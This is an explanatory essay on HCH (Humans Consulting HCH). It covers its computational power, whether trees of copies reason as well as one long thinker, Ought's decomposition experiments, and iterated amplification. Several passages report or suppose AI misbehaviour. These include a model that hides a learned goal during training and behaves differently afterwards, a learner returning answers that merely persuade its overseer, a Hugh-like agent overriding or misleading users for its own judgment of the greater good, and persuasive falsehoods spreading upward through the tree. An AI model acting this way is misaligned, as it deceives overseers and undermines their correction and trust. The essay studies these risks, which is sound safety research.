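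| EXP | A number of steps up to 2 to the power of a polynomial | The same question about Go with no limit on turns |
| R | Any amount of time and memory, as long as it always stops with an answer | Any problem that some program reliably solves |

For a question of length 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2^*n* has 31 digits.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. A computer can fill only a polynomial amount of memory in a polynomial number of steps, so P lies inside PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can go through at most exponentially many states before it repeats one and loops, so PSPACE lies inside EXP. Theorists have proved that EXP is larger than P and that R is larger than EXP, and most believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE.

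### Passing the whole tape along

Hubinger's proofs use Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each cell, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, what the machine writes in the cell, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and what the next state is. Any computer program can run on such a machine.

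Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. Take a problem in PSPACE and a Turing machine that solves it with a polynomial amount of tape. *H* follows two rules:

1. If it receives the original question, it writes down the machine's starting state and tape, asks a copy for the result from there, and returns the reply.
2. If it receives a state and a tape, it carries out one step. If the machine stops, *H* returns "accept" or "reject". Otherwise it asks a copy for the result from the new state and tape, and returns the reply.

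This is Christiano's method for long computations. The last copy carries out the final step itself, so its answer is correct. Each earlier copy does one step and relays the next copy's answer, so its answer is correct too, as in his chess example. *H* stays within its time limit because copying a tape of polynomial length takes polynomial time.

Hubinger pointed out that his results were only lower bounds, so HCH might be able to do more. The PSPACE bound turned out to be too low.

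### Asking about one cell at a time

A machine running in exponential time can write on exponentially many cells, so its tape may not fit into a message. But *H* can ask what is in a single cell.

For example, a machine can check whether a row of 1s has an even length. It starts on cell 1 in the state "even". When it reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves right, and switches between "even" and "odd". When it reaches a blank cell, it stops, accepting if its state is "even" and rejecting if "odd". With seven 1s on the tape, it reaches cell 8 after seven steps and rejects on the eighth step.

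*H* can find this out by asking, "What is in cell 8 after step 8?" The answer consists of the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so only three cells can affect the answer: cells 7, 8 and 9 after step 7. The copy asks about each and gets these replies:

- Cell 7 contains a 0.
- Cell 8 is blank, and the head is there in the state "odd".
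- Cell 9 is blank.

The copy looks up "odd" and "blank" in the table of rules, and replies that cell 8 is blank and that the machine has stopped there and rejected.

The copy that answered the question about cell 8 after step 7 had asked about cells 7, 8 and 9 after step 6. It learned that the head was on cell 7, reading a 1 in the state "even", and concluded that step 7 moved the head to cell 8 and changed the state to "odd". In general, to answer "What is in cell *i* after step *s*?", a copy asks about cells *i* − 1, *i* and *i* + 1 after step *s* − 1. At step 0, a copy reads the answer off the input, so every question has to include the input.

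The tree below the first question contains

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁸ = (3⁹ − 1)/2 = 9,841

nodes, counting the one at the top. Most of them repeat work that others are doing. All three of the top node's children, for example, ask what is in cell 8 after step 6. Going back one step adds only one new cell on each side, so the number of different questions is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 17 = 81. The waste grows quickly with the number of steps.

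| Steps | Nodes in the tree | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 121 | 25 |
| 8 | 9,841 | 81 |
| 20 | 5,230,176,601 | 441 |

In HCH the repetition doesn't matter, because the number of copies is unlimited and nobody waits.

The questions also stay short. If the machine runs for 2^100 steps, *H* can write any step number in at most 101 binary digits, and a cell number needs about as many. The tape could have more than 10^30 cells by then, but each message contains only the input, two numbers and a few words. The method would fail if *H* had to count in tally marks, because the messages would be too long.

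The top node still has to know which cell to ask about. Here that is easy, since the machine stops on the first blank cell. Other machines may stop anywhere, but one can always add rules that make them return to cell 1 before stopping.

A commenter sketched a version of this argument under Hubinger's post, with separate questions about what a cell contains and where the head is. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing his own proof, which he published later that month, thanking Sam Eisenstat for help. His *H* numbers the cells from the head, so it asks for "the state and symbol at the head after *i* steps" and "the symbol *j* cells from the head after *i* steps". The top node computes an upper bound on the machine's running time and asks for the state after that many steps. Each question again requires only a few questions about the previous step, so weak HCH accesses EXP.

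### Why depth matters

The EXP proof gives a stronger result than the PSPACE proof because its waiting copies have to remember more. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, since the chain in the PSPACE proof and the tree in the EXP proof can both be exponentially deep. In the chain, a copy returns whatever reply it gets, so a computer simulating the chain could delete each copy as soon as it had asked its question. In the tree, a copy may have to remember two answers while it waits for the third. Exponentially many copies can be waiting on one branch, and together they can store far more than fits into any single message.

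The PSPACE result needs only a shallow tree, not a long chain. Suppose *H* wants the state and tape after 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. It asks one copy for the state and tape after the first 2^19 steps, then gives that reply to a second copy and asks for the state and tape 2^19 steps later. Each copy splits its share in the same way until only single steps are left. The tree has about two million nodes but is only 20 levels deep, whereas a chain would be about a million levels deep. For 2^*k* steps, the depth is *k*, so a tree of polynomial depth can carry out exponentially many steps.

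A tree of polynomial depth also can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can work through it one branch at a time, storing only the nodes between the top and its current position, then reusing the memory for the next branch. It stores a polynomial number of nodes at a time, each with a polynomial amount of text. Irving and colleagues describe amplification as "polynomial depth recursion". If the depth is a constant, such as ten, HCH can solve only problems in P, because the whole tree has only polynomially many nodes.

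Weak HCH therefore gives P at constant depth, PSPACE at polynomial depth and at least EXP at unlimited depth. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) notes that debate with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time judge also gives exactly PSPACE.

The results for polynomial and unlimited depth match theorems about *alternating* Turing machines, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published in 1981. An alternating machine can have several possible next steps. In some states it accepts if at least one of them leads to acceptance, and in others only if all of them do. Similarly, in a game, Black can force a win on Black's turn if at least one move leads to a winning position for Black, and on White's turn only if every move does. *H* can evaluate such a machine by asking one copy about each next step and combining the replies with "or" or "and".

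If an alternating machine must stop within polynomial time, its tree has polynomial depth and it can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. If its memory is polynomially limited but its time is not, the tree can be exponentially deep and the machine can solve exactly the problems in EXP. This is why the limit on turns affects how hard Go is to solve.

The same distinction applies to language models that call themselves. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a model that can hand a subtask to a fresh run of itself and see only the answer, much as a node in weak HCH does. With unlimited depth, the model can solve any problem that takes time exponential in the amount of text it can see at once. With constant depth, it can solve only problems that need memory at most proportional to that amount. This is still more than HCH can solve at constant depth,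 because one run of the model can make exponentially many calls one after another, while Hugh has to finish within *t*.

Yang and colleagues give two proofs of the result for unlimited depth. One evaluates an alternating machine as *H* does above. The other uses separate calls to find the machine's state, the head's position and the contents of a cell, and can take about 4^*T* calls for a computation of *T* steps. Yang and colleagues note that storing and reusing answers would reduce this to a number exponential in the length of the visible text, but their basic model has no way to store them.

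### A table of every short question

Storing answers also shows that weak HCH can't solve problems outside EXP. Messages have polynomial length, so there are only exponentially many possible questions. A computer can make a table with one row for each question and all the answers blank. Then it runs *H* on each question in turn, looking up replies to *H*'s questions in the table. If *H* asks a question whose answer is still blank, the computer leaves the current row blank and moves on. Otherwise it writes down *H*'s answer.

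This process builds the least fixed point, which leaves endless calls without an answer. The computer stops after a pass that fills in nothing new. With *N* rows there are at most about *N* passes, so the computer runs *H* at most about *N*² times. *N* is exponential and each run takes polynomial time, so the total time is still exponential. Yang and colleagues use the same argument for a broad family of systems that call themselves.

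When HCH runs as a program, its power at unlimited depth is exactly EXP, because Hubinger's lower bound matches this upper bound. The size of the tree does not affect the bound. With Christiano's narrow channel and a fixed *H*, a table of 100 million rows contains everything HCH can return.

The argument works only if a single limit on message length applies to the whole tree. If each copy instead got time polynomial in the length of *its own* question, it could send a slightly longer message than it had received, and an exponentially long chain could end with exponentially long messages. *H* could then go back to passing along the whole tape, however long it was. The definition HCH_{h,t,ℓ} rules this out by using the same *t* and *ℓ* for every node.

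### What pointers change

Hubinger proved that strong HCH with pointers accesses R, so it can solve any problem that a program can reliably solve. The proof again uses the method of passing the tape along, but most of the tape now stays behind pointers.

Take the machine that counts 1s, after three steps. The head is on cell 4, the state is "odd", and the symbol under the head is a 1. A copy receives these facts along with two pointers, #1 for everything to the left of the head and #2 for everything to the right. The machine has to write a 0 and move right, so the copy opens #2 and finds "1, then #3". It then asks the next copy for the result from this position:

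- The state is "even", and the symbol under the head is a 1.
- The tape on the left is "0, then #1", which the copy puts behind a new pointer.
- The tape on the right is #3.

The copy looks at two symbols, no matter how long the tape is. In Hubinger's version, copying the original question into each message is the only step that takes longer as the question gets longer. The method therefore works for any machine that always stops, however much tape it uses.

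The table of questions no longer limits what HCH can compute. Two copies might both receive "What is the result from state 'odd', symbol 1, left #1, right #2?" with pointers to different tapes, so they need separate rows. There are infinitely many possible tapes, so no finite table can hold them all.

Strong HCH can't go beyond R, at least when *H* is an algorithm. A computer with unlimited time and memory could then run the whole tree, so a program can solve any problem that HCH reliably solves. For example, simulating an arbitrary program won't settle whether it ever stops, because a program that runs forever creates an endless chain of copies.

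Hubinger's proof doesn't use follow-up messages, but it needs pointers to data, which not every account of strong HCH includes. A version with follow-ups and pointers to copies could get the same result. Hugh can ask one copy to remember a 0 and a pointer to a second copy, which remembers the next symbol and a pointer to a third, and so on. To read the tape, he asks a copy for the symbol and pointer it remembers.

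The difference between weak and strong HCH is even larger when *t* and *ℓ* are fixed. Complexity classes describe what happens as questions get longer, so the results for weak HCH assume that *t* and *ℓ* grow with the question. If *t* stays at 15 minutes and *ℓ* at one page, weak HCH can receive only finitely many questions. Strong HCH has pointers, so one fixed *t* and *ℓ* are enough for every problem in R. *H* can simulate a *universal* Turing machine, which has a single table of rules and can run any program written on its tape. *H* can access both the program and the input through pointers, and each step takes the same few minutes. However, the system that looks up the pointers needs unlimited memory.

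### Can a real system reach these answers?

In a comment on Hubinger's post, one reader used these results to object to existing safety arguments for HCH and similar proposals. Those arguments are about the proposals at equilibrium, meaning once training has reached its target exactly. The reader argued that no real machine can reach equilibrium, because the proposals would solve problems outside P there, and machines that people can build don't solve such problems. The reader concluded that the arguments don't establish that a system trained in practice would be safe.

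The reader had to assume that P doesn't contain PSPACE, which nobody had proved. Hubinger's later result makes this assumption unnecessary for HCH, because EXP provably contains problems outside P.

Others questioned the claim about real machines, because computers can solve small instances of problems outside P and fail at huge instances of some problems in P. One commenter said he could solve small logic puzzles of a type that becomes intractable as it grows, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. He also thought it useful to know what happens at the optimum even if training never reaches it. For example, he trusted a learning algorithm more if it provably works under ideal conditions.

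Hubinger agreed that arguments about the equilibrium don't necessarily carry over to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for a proposal. He thought it meant that researchers need to find guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium, though he didn't offer one. Irving and colleagues had left a similar gap in their case for debate. They hoped that systems near optimal play would still try to be honest and would only sometimes miss an argument, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

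The objection is strongest for questions with enormous trees. A trained model could match HCH exactly on 351 × 5019, where the realised tree has five nodes, but not on every problem in EXP. The proofs don't establish what it will return on the problems it can't solve. A user would need to know which kind of question they were asking before relying on an argument about the equilibrium.

### Algorithms don't misread

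Unlike a polynomial-time algorithm, Hugh can get tired, misread a digit or lose his place. Each copy starts fresh, so tiredness doesn't build up across copies, but one slip can still ruin a long computation. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting its step wrong, a chain of a million steps has only about a 37% chance of being free of errors.

If the slips are independent, Hugh can correct for them. Suppose he asks each of the three questions about neighbouring cells three times and takes the majority. Let *ε* be the chance that a copy makes a slip of its own, and *p* the chance that a reply is wrong. A majority of three fails only if at least two replies are wrong, which has a probability of at most 3*p*². With three questions, the chance that the copy gives a wrong answer is at most

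*ε* + 9*p*².

If *ε* is 0.1%, the error rate settles at no more than about 0.101%, however deep the tree is. The method works for any *ε* below 1/36, or about 2.8%.

Voting won't help if Hugh reliably misunderstands one of the machine's rules, because all three copies will then make the same mistake.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest how errors add up in a trained system. They trained a small model to reproduce a program's search for a winning line in Go on a 4 × 4 board, with a separate call for each position. On new positions like those in its training data, the model reproduced the whole search without error 91.8% of the time. On positions that needed much longer searches, averaging 316 calls, it did so 38.5% of the time. If the errors were spread evenly, it got about 99.7% of those calls right. Splitting the work helped a great deal, since an equally large model that wrote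 the whole search as one text succeeded on only 1.0% of the longer searches.

The model in this experiment learned from a program that could already search, and the proofs about HCH make a similar assumption. They show that for every problem in the class, a suitable *H* exists, and whoever chooses *H* can build the right Turing machine into it. The existence of an algorithm can mean little, as a commenter on Hubinger's post illustrated with a very fast algorithm for printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem. That algorithm exists because someone can store the finished proof in the program, but it would not have helped anyone who was still looking for the proof.

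Another commenter found Hubinger's proofs less convincing than the original proof about debate because he didn't expect any of these systems to work by simulating Turing machines. In the debate proof, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can check, which is also how people hope a real debate would go. In the proofs about HCH, a copy follows a table of rules and doesn't need to know what the computation is for. Hugh has no such table when he has to choose between two used cars, so he and his copies have to work out which questions to ask.

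## Does a tree of short-lived copies reason as well as one person thinking for a long time?

Even without such rules, supporters of HCH hope that a tree of copies of Hugh, each with an hour or a day to think, would get about as far as Hugh would if he could think alone for centuries. This requires the tree to be as capable as Hugh would be with all that time, and the copies to keep his aims at every level.

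Some defenders don't take the comparison literally. In an online discussion of training methods based on HCH, a sceptic asked where the idea had come from and saw no reason to expect it to be true. Someone replied that the safety argument needs a weaker claim, that a large team of non-expert copies could match an expert. The sceptic thought this made more sense, because nothing in the structure of HCH makes it equivalent to long thought. Another participant said that 10,000 years of human thought isn't a clear standard either, and that nobody could take a person's aims for granted after so long.

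### Buying a house with an army of copies

The same discussion includes a simple example in favour, in which a woman is deciding where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and she cares about dozens of features, such as safety, price and whether she can walk to the shops. Given enough time, she would look into all of them herself, but she can instead have a separate copy of herself check each feature of each neighbourhood. Other copies combine these checks into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and others compare the neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left.

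Assessing 30 features of 30 neighbourhoods in each of 200 cities takes 180,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, these would take one person about 22 years of full-time work. The tournament between the 6,000 neighbourhoods needs only 13 rounds. In HCH, all of this fits into the root's own 15 minutes.

The example works because she knows beforehand what to check. Suppose that after 50 visits, the lone house-hunter notices she has disliked every street near a main road. She adds traffic noise to her list and goes back. A copy who sees only the crime figures for one neighbourhood can't notice this, and the copies above her won't either unless one of them thinks to ask.

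In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu argues that the method extends to nearly everything. Hugh can make partial progress on a question, write it down, and ask a copy to continue, so a tree can imitate one person thinking for a long time. It could then imitate a team of such people, a corporation made up of such teams, and eventually many interacting corporations. Zhu concludes that even weak HCH could do the mental work of an economy the size of the United States'.

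Zhu also thinks that tasks that look indivisible can often be divided. Working on a hard mathematical problem, for example, splits into thinking of possible approaches and trying each one. Thinking of approaches splits further into examining features of the problem and asking whether Hugh has solved anything similar.

Zhu's argument depends mostly on its first step, which is that a tree of short-lived copies can imitate one person thinking for a long time. Once that is established, adding more thinkers is easy. But the quality of the imitation is limited by the notes each copy leaves for the next.

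### A century in one head

Harth tests that step by comparing a node at the top of a tree, who has one hour, with a person who thinks for a hundred years. The long thinker also splits problems. For example, someone choosing a Christmas present asks herself what her friend enjoys, then what the friend has complained about lately. Both she and the node can use earlier answers to choose the next question. Harth sees two differences. The node can switch between asking and answering only a limited number of times, and copies can communicate only in writing.

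He models the limit on switching with a little algebra. Understanding a problem helps people ask better questions about it, so he supposes that each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* of the progress already made. If *f*(*n*) is the progress after *n* questions, and *f*(0) = 1, then

*f*(*n*) = *f*(*n* − 1) + *c* · *f*(*n* − 1), which gives *f*(*n*) = (1 + *c*)^*n*.

He rejects the more hopeful idea that each answer covers a fixed share of the distance to the solution, however hard the problem is. Answering one good question can nearly settle an exercise about complex numbers, but it barely helps with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

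Suppose Hugh has time for 30 questions and *c* is 0.5. His progress grows by a factor of 1.5^30, or about 190,000. The long thinker has no copies to give her finished answers, so Harth assumes each question is worth only a thousandth as much to her, which makes her *c* 0.0005. She overtakes Hugh after about 24,000 questions. At ten seconds each, that takes less than three days of her hundred years.

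Harth concludes that HCH can answer questions perfectly only up to some level of difficulty. Up to that level, a node who gets perfect answers from his children can give a perfect answer himself. Beyond it, an hour is too short to build up the necessary understanding, even if every reply is perfect. Hugh could ask a copy what to ask next, but Harth doesn't expect this to help much. Good questions tend to come out of earlier answers, so finding them may be about as hard as solving the problem.

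The numbers above are for nodes that start from nothing. If Hugh hands his progress to a copy, as Zhu proposes, the number of questions along the chain has no limit. The objection then depends on how much of his understanding Hugh can put into words, and here Harth's case is stronger. A copy may not realise that something he found out in passing matters more than the question he received. Harth believes that one of the main concepts in his series of essays began as a footnote. He might never have developed it if a copy had written the footnote and reported only the main result.

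Skills are even harder to pass on. Some mental steps feel like single acts with practice, and learning a new one can take many examples. Zhu hopes shared memory would let strong HCH accumulate knowledge, but each copy would still have only an hour to practise.

A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams described a similar problem. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to one another and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a software change, and someone has to know about both to see that. He expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

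A similar test is an AI that proves theorems by reasoning as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Christiano hopes HCH could understand whatever such an AI knows with only a constant factor more work. A critic replied that the copies might first have to work out how the AI reasons and then reproduce that reasoning, and that the work of disentangling it could grow much faster than the AI itself. The amount of work alone doesn't defeat HCH if it has unlimited copies, but it matters for any attempt to approximate HCH.

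Harth's conclusion, which he calls tentative, is that HCH wouldn't be superintelligent unless it resorted to brute force.

### Is HCH an infinite bureaucracy?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing HCH to real bureaucracies. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he calls it "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and expects it to fail for the same reasons they do. Defenders answer that copies of Hugh have no careers to advance. Wentworth replies that most people in bureaucracies are trying to help, and that their organisations still work badly because good ways of dividing a problem are scarce. For example, he expects a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows the law to write a worse contract together than one person who knows both.

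Wei Dai, though sceptical about HCH himself, thought Wentworth had generalised too quickly from offices to copies. Economists attribute many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets to people's differing interests, and most of those explanations wouldn't apply if everyone had the same interests. Dai asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour still wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth replied that people who share a goal still need information about one another. He had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, yet they spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Then they let each person do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The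 negotiations largely stopped, because each person knew from the price how bad a risk was for the others.

Dai answered that working out such costs is laborious, but that labour isn't scarce in HCH. This is a good reply if the amount of work is the only problem. Wentworth's more serious objection is about the person at the top, whose work nobody else can do. If Hugh can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud, he probably can't identify an adviser who can. If the copies below misunderstand what he wants, nobody else in the tree knows what he meant.

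One defender replied that HCH could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Hugh would pass a difficult question unchanged to something like a scientific community instead of splitting it himself. Many teams there would try different approaches and criticise each other's work. Copies could ask at every step whether a question was ambiguous and follow pointers back to its source. "Hugh" could also be a hand-picked team with good tools.

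Wentworth accepted that HCH could do this if the people in it knew how to organise it, but he doubted that they would. If a tree overlooks an important question, its answer may look as good as one that overlooks nothing, so the people in charge may not see the mistake or learn from it. Written questions add another risk, because Hugh's wording may not match what he meant, and even careful teams may then answer the wrong question.

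Wentworth admits that a person thinking alone also can't check for questions that never occur to them. He regards a simulation of one person's long reflection as a special case because it does as well as that person would have done. Any scheme that divides the thinking differently needs a separate argument that it doesn't make such oversights more likely.

Shah gave a reason to expect copies to do better than offices. Training one Hugh trains every copy, so designers could prepare him far more thoroughly than any company could prepare its staff. Wentworth found this convincing and thought somebody should test it on people.

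### What Ought's experiments tested

Ought had already begun to test how well people can do work that is split into small pieces, though with strangers instead of copies of one person. In its programming relay, players took ten-minute turns and solved only four of 40 problems, but that is weak evidence against HCH. Fifteen of the problems had at most five players, so they received at most 50 minutes of work, and some would have taken one person longer than that. The players could also see the whole problem, while a node in HCH sees only its own question.

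Some groups did build on earlier work. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly extended what others had done and got the right answer. On another problem, 13 attempts brought the group to within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. But one player told Wentworth that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that players tended to solve problems when somebody ignored the notes and did the whole thing in a single turn.

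Shah had expected something like this before anyone played. He predicted that a relay would need over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, to solve one hard problem, unless it included someone who could solve it in under ten minutes. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, thought it provided little evidence about the larger question, because he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software. In at least one document, the players proposed using some turns only to tidy the notes.

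Ought also ran tree-shaped experiments, which limited each worker's time and the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace (Ought, 2018). Some participants acted as oracles, with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether the work could be divided, leaving the more interesting ones to the other participants.

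Ought then moved from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation (*What we do and why*, 2019). In a typical experiment, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which became a new experiment with another judge. More than 60 participants worked on these experiments, for a total of over 150 hours a week.

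Ought (2020) gives full results for a simpler design that used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with quotations and, in the larger version, intermediate claims. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument failed.

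The table shows the results for three sizes of argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 the argument had intermediate claims as well.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges could therefore catch some bad arguments without anyone seeing the whole argument. But Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to keep false claims out. Under another reasonable rule, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed at depth 2. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results don't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

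The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids" and "brats", which made the claim seem true. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was spread across the review, and the second expert could reply only with short quotations. In another case, one reader had to see a whole paragraph to tell that the reviewer liked the film, because no single sentence showed it. Ought suggested using larger trees and letting the expert write rebuttals in their own words, but hadn't yet tried either.

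These experiments test only part of what HCH needs, because experts who had read everything divided up the argument. In HCH, a Hugh who doesn't yet understand the problem has to do this himself. Harth gives an exercise in linear algebra as an example. Someone who knows the proof can break it into seven claims, one of which is that

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what the exercise is about. Finding the proof is much harder, so Harth considers debate, where capable AI systems supply the steps, more promising than HCH.

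Ought ended its evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool that helps people make forecasts. Harth later gave an 85% chance that Ought wouldn't get people in a structure like strong HCH to do the equivalent of solving a textbook's hardest exercise, if none of them knew the subject and each had at most 30 minutes. A commenter agreed that a small group probably couldn't do it, but didn't think the failure would count heavily against HCH. Ought had chosen tasks where success would support a case for safety, so failure wouldn't show that far larger trees must fail too.

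### How one message can spread

Even a very capable tree is no use to Hugh if his aims get lost in delegation. Zhu accepts that if well-meaning assistants delegate to one another through 100 layers, the last will probably have a badly distorted idea of the goal. Christiano would make every assistant cautious about this distortion, so that it goes back and asks whenever it is unsure what the people above it would approve of.

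Wentworth describes a failure that caution may not prevent. A copy far down the tree ignores his question and instead writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the copy's parent finds the argument compelling, the parent passes it on, and so does the next copy up, who is the same person with the same blind spots. The more persuasive the message is, the further it travels, even if it is false.

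The size of the tree makes this worse. If one copy in a million writes such a message, a tree of a billion copies produces a thousand of them. A copy who receives two of these messages has to choose which to send upward. The one that reaches the root may be the most persuasive, although no copy intended to deceive anyone.

One commenter expected the dangerous messages that survive being passed between copies to resemble exaggerated forms of ordinary human enthusiasms and fears. The commenter reasoned that a text that works through a precise pattern, as a flashing light does, would lose its effect as soon as a copy changed a few words. A message can last only if a copy who receives a slightly garbled version naturally restores it.

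Short messages leave less room for a persuasive argument, but they have the drawback discussed earlier. Designers could also have copies inspect one another's records, or give Hugh a rulebook that tells him to decline dangerous topics. Dai objected that if politics is one of those topics, people lose the tree's help with moral and social progress. Another suggestion was to put Hugh in a laboratory, because copies that can test many of their claims by experiment are harder to mislead with persuasive falsehoods. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. He thought copies of himself would probably watch for persuasive falsehoods anyway, but he doubted his own judgment because most people probably believe the same of themselves.

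### A Hugh who won't answer

Even if none of this happens and every copy keeps Hugh's aims, the user may not get an answer. In one critic's extreme example, someone asks HCH for the capital of France, but Hugh knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. A decent Hugh replies "42", and so does an HCH that is true to him. The altruistic Hugh who returned a cancer treatment instead of answering a trivial question behaved the same way.

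The critic concludes that HCH is an agent, not a tool. Hugh's good character outside the tree is limited reassurance, because inside it he has vastly more thinking power. A person who would never mislead anyone in ordinary life might do so if he had good reason to believe that a catastrophe was coming and he had no time to persuade people honestly.

More commonly, the user may ask the wrong question. If Hugh can think of a question whose answer would do a thousand times as much good, he may answer that instead. Asking HCH to choose the questions avoids this conflict, but then HCH supplies both the questions and the answers, and the critic argues that the users, if anything, are the tool.

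A philosophy student who had written about HCH replied that the first system only needs to be an obedient research assistant. It can work on whatever its users ask, even poor questions, and help them design something better later. The critic didn't object to such an assistant but hadn't seen an argument that imitating Hugh would produce one. The case for trusting HCH is that it does what Hugh would do, and an obedient version would have to act differently from him whenever he would rather not answer. A filter that blocks irrelevant replies wouldn't change his motives. If Hugh believes the world depends on the number 42, he will look for a way to work it into an answer about Paris.

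## How closely can a system that can be built approximate HCH?

Christiano's 2016 post includes three versions of HCH that someone could run. Each keeps the recursion but replaces the perfect copies with something that exists.

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm, *P*. It is *P*'s prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, *A*, which learns to produce whatever gets the highest score. Hugh gives the scores, and he can consult max-HCHᴬ before he does.
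- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a market. Traders bet on what Hugh will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, and the market's prediction is the answer.

HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with *P*'s prediction of HCH, but the two can give different answers. Suppose HCHᴾ wrongly returns 1,507,500 for 300 × 5019 but gets the other two products right. Hugh adds up the replies and says that 351 × 5019 is 1,763,469, so a good predictor of Hugh should return that wrong number. If someone asked *P* to predict HCH itself, *P* might predict that perfect copies of Hugh would multiply correctly, and return the correct product, 1,761,669.

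Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but it is easier to implement. Engineers can put Hugh in front of the machine, record what he says and train *P* on the record, but they can't record answers from HCH.

None of the three versions can be more capable than its predictor, learner or market, because that component produces the final answer. If *P* can't predict how Hugh would finish a proof, HCHᴾ can't return the proof, no matter how helpful the replies he would have received. This limit applies to a fixed *P*. Hugh using the machine may still do better than the machine alone, and iterated amplification uses that difference to train a better machine.

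Christiano didn't know whether the three versions could even match their components, but he guessed that max-HCHᴬ probably could and the other two probably couldn't. He gave no reason, but a likely one is that a predictor has to return what Hugh would say, while a learner can return any answer Hugh scores highly, including one he could never have written. This also means the learner can return an answer that merely persuades him.

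### One more level with every round

Rafael Harth's comment under Christiano's post describes how to approach HCHᴾ in rounds. Let *M*₀ be a model that has learned to imitate Hugh working alone. In each later round, a new model learns to imitate Hugh when he can consult the previous one:

*M*_*k*(*q*) ≈ *h*(*q*, *M*_{*k*−1}).

If every imitation were perfect, *M*_*k* would give the same answers as truncated HCH of depth *k*. *M*₀ matches Hugh answering without help. If *M*₁ matches a tree of depth 1, then Hugh consulting *M*₁ is the root of a tree of depth 2, and *M*₂ learns to imitate that root.

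In the multiplication example, *M*₀ can answer 3 × 5019, *M*₁ can answer 300 × 5019, and *M*₂ can answer 351 × 5019. Full HCH is the limit of this sequence, which nobody ever reaches because each round needs its own training.

Hubinger suggests that the model could answer some of the training questions instead of Hugh, for instance when its confidence in the answer is high.

### What gets lost on the way

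A real model loses most of the tree's computation as well as the levels below depth *k*. If each copy asks ten subqueries, *M*₉ is supposed to imitate 1.1 billion copies, yet it answers in a single run. It can do this only if some method gets the same answer with far less computation. Such a method exists for multiplication but may not exist for a search through a billion unrelated cases.

Imitation errors can also build up. Suppose that each round introduces a new error in a fraction *ε* of the answers, and that Hugh needs *b* correct replies to answer correctly. Then the error rate *e*_*k* after round *k* satisfies

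*e*_*k* ≤ *ε* + *b* · *e*_{*k*−1}, with *e*₀ = *ε*.

If *ε* is 0.1% and *b* is 3, the bound is 0.4% after one further round, 1.3% after two and 36.4% after five. This is a worst case, and Hugh can improve on it by checking replies or asking several times. Without such checks, extra rounds can make the answers worse.

The most worrying departure from HCH is that the model may learn a goal of its own. Such a model could give Hugh's answers throughout training, because that is the best way to get through it, and behave differently afterwards. To catch this, Hubinger proposes that a human inspect the model whenever the training target changes. The human would have tools for examining its internal workings, inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the previous model's help.

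This inspector is at least as capable as the system the model is learning to imitate. But the model may surpass that system if it finds a shorter way to do the same work, which Hubinger says it must do for the training to be practical. Even an inspector more capable than the model could fail if hiding a goal is easier than finding it. Because a model that ignores the consequences of its answers has no reason to deceive anyone, he suggests the simpler check of whether the model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, or by the answer's consequences.

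### The experiments of 2018

In one of Christiano and colleagues' five toy problems, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles.

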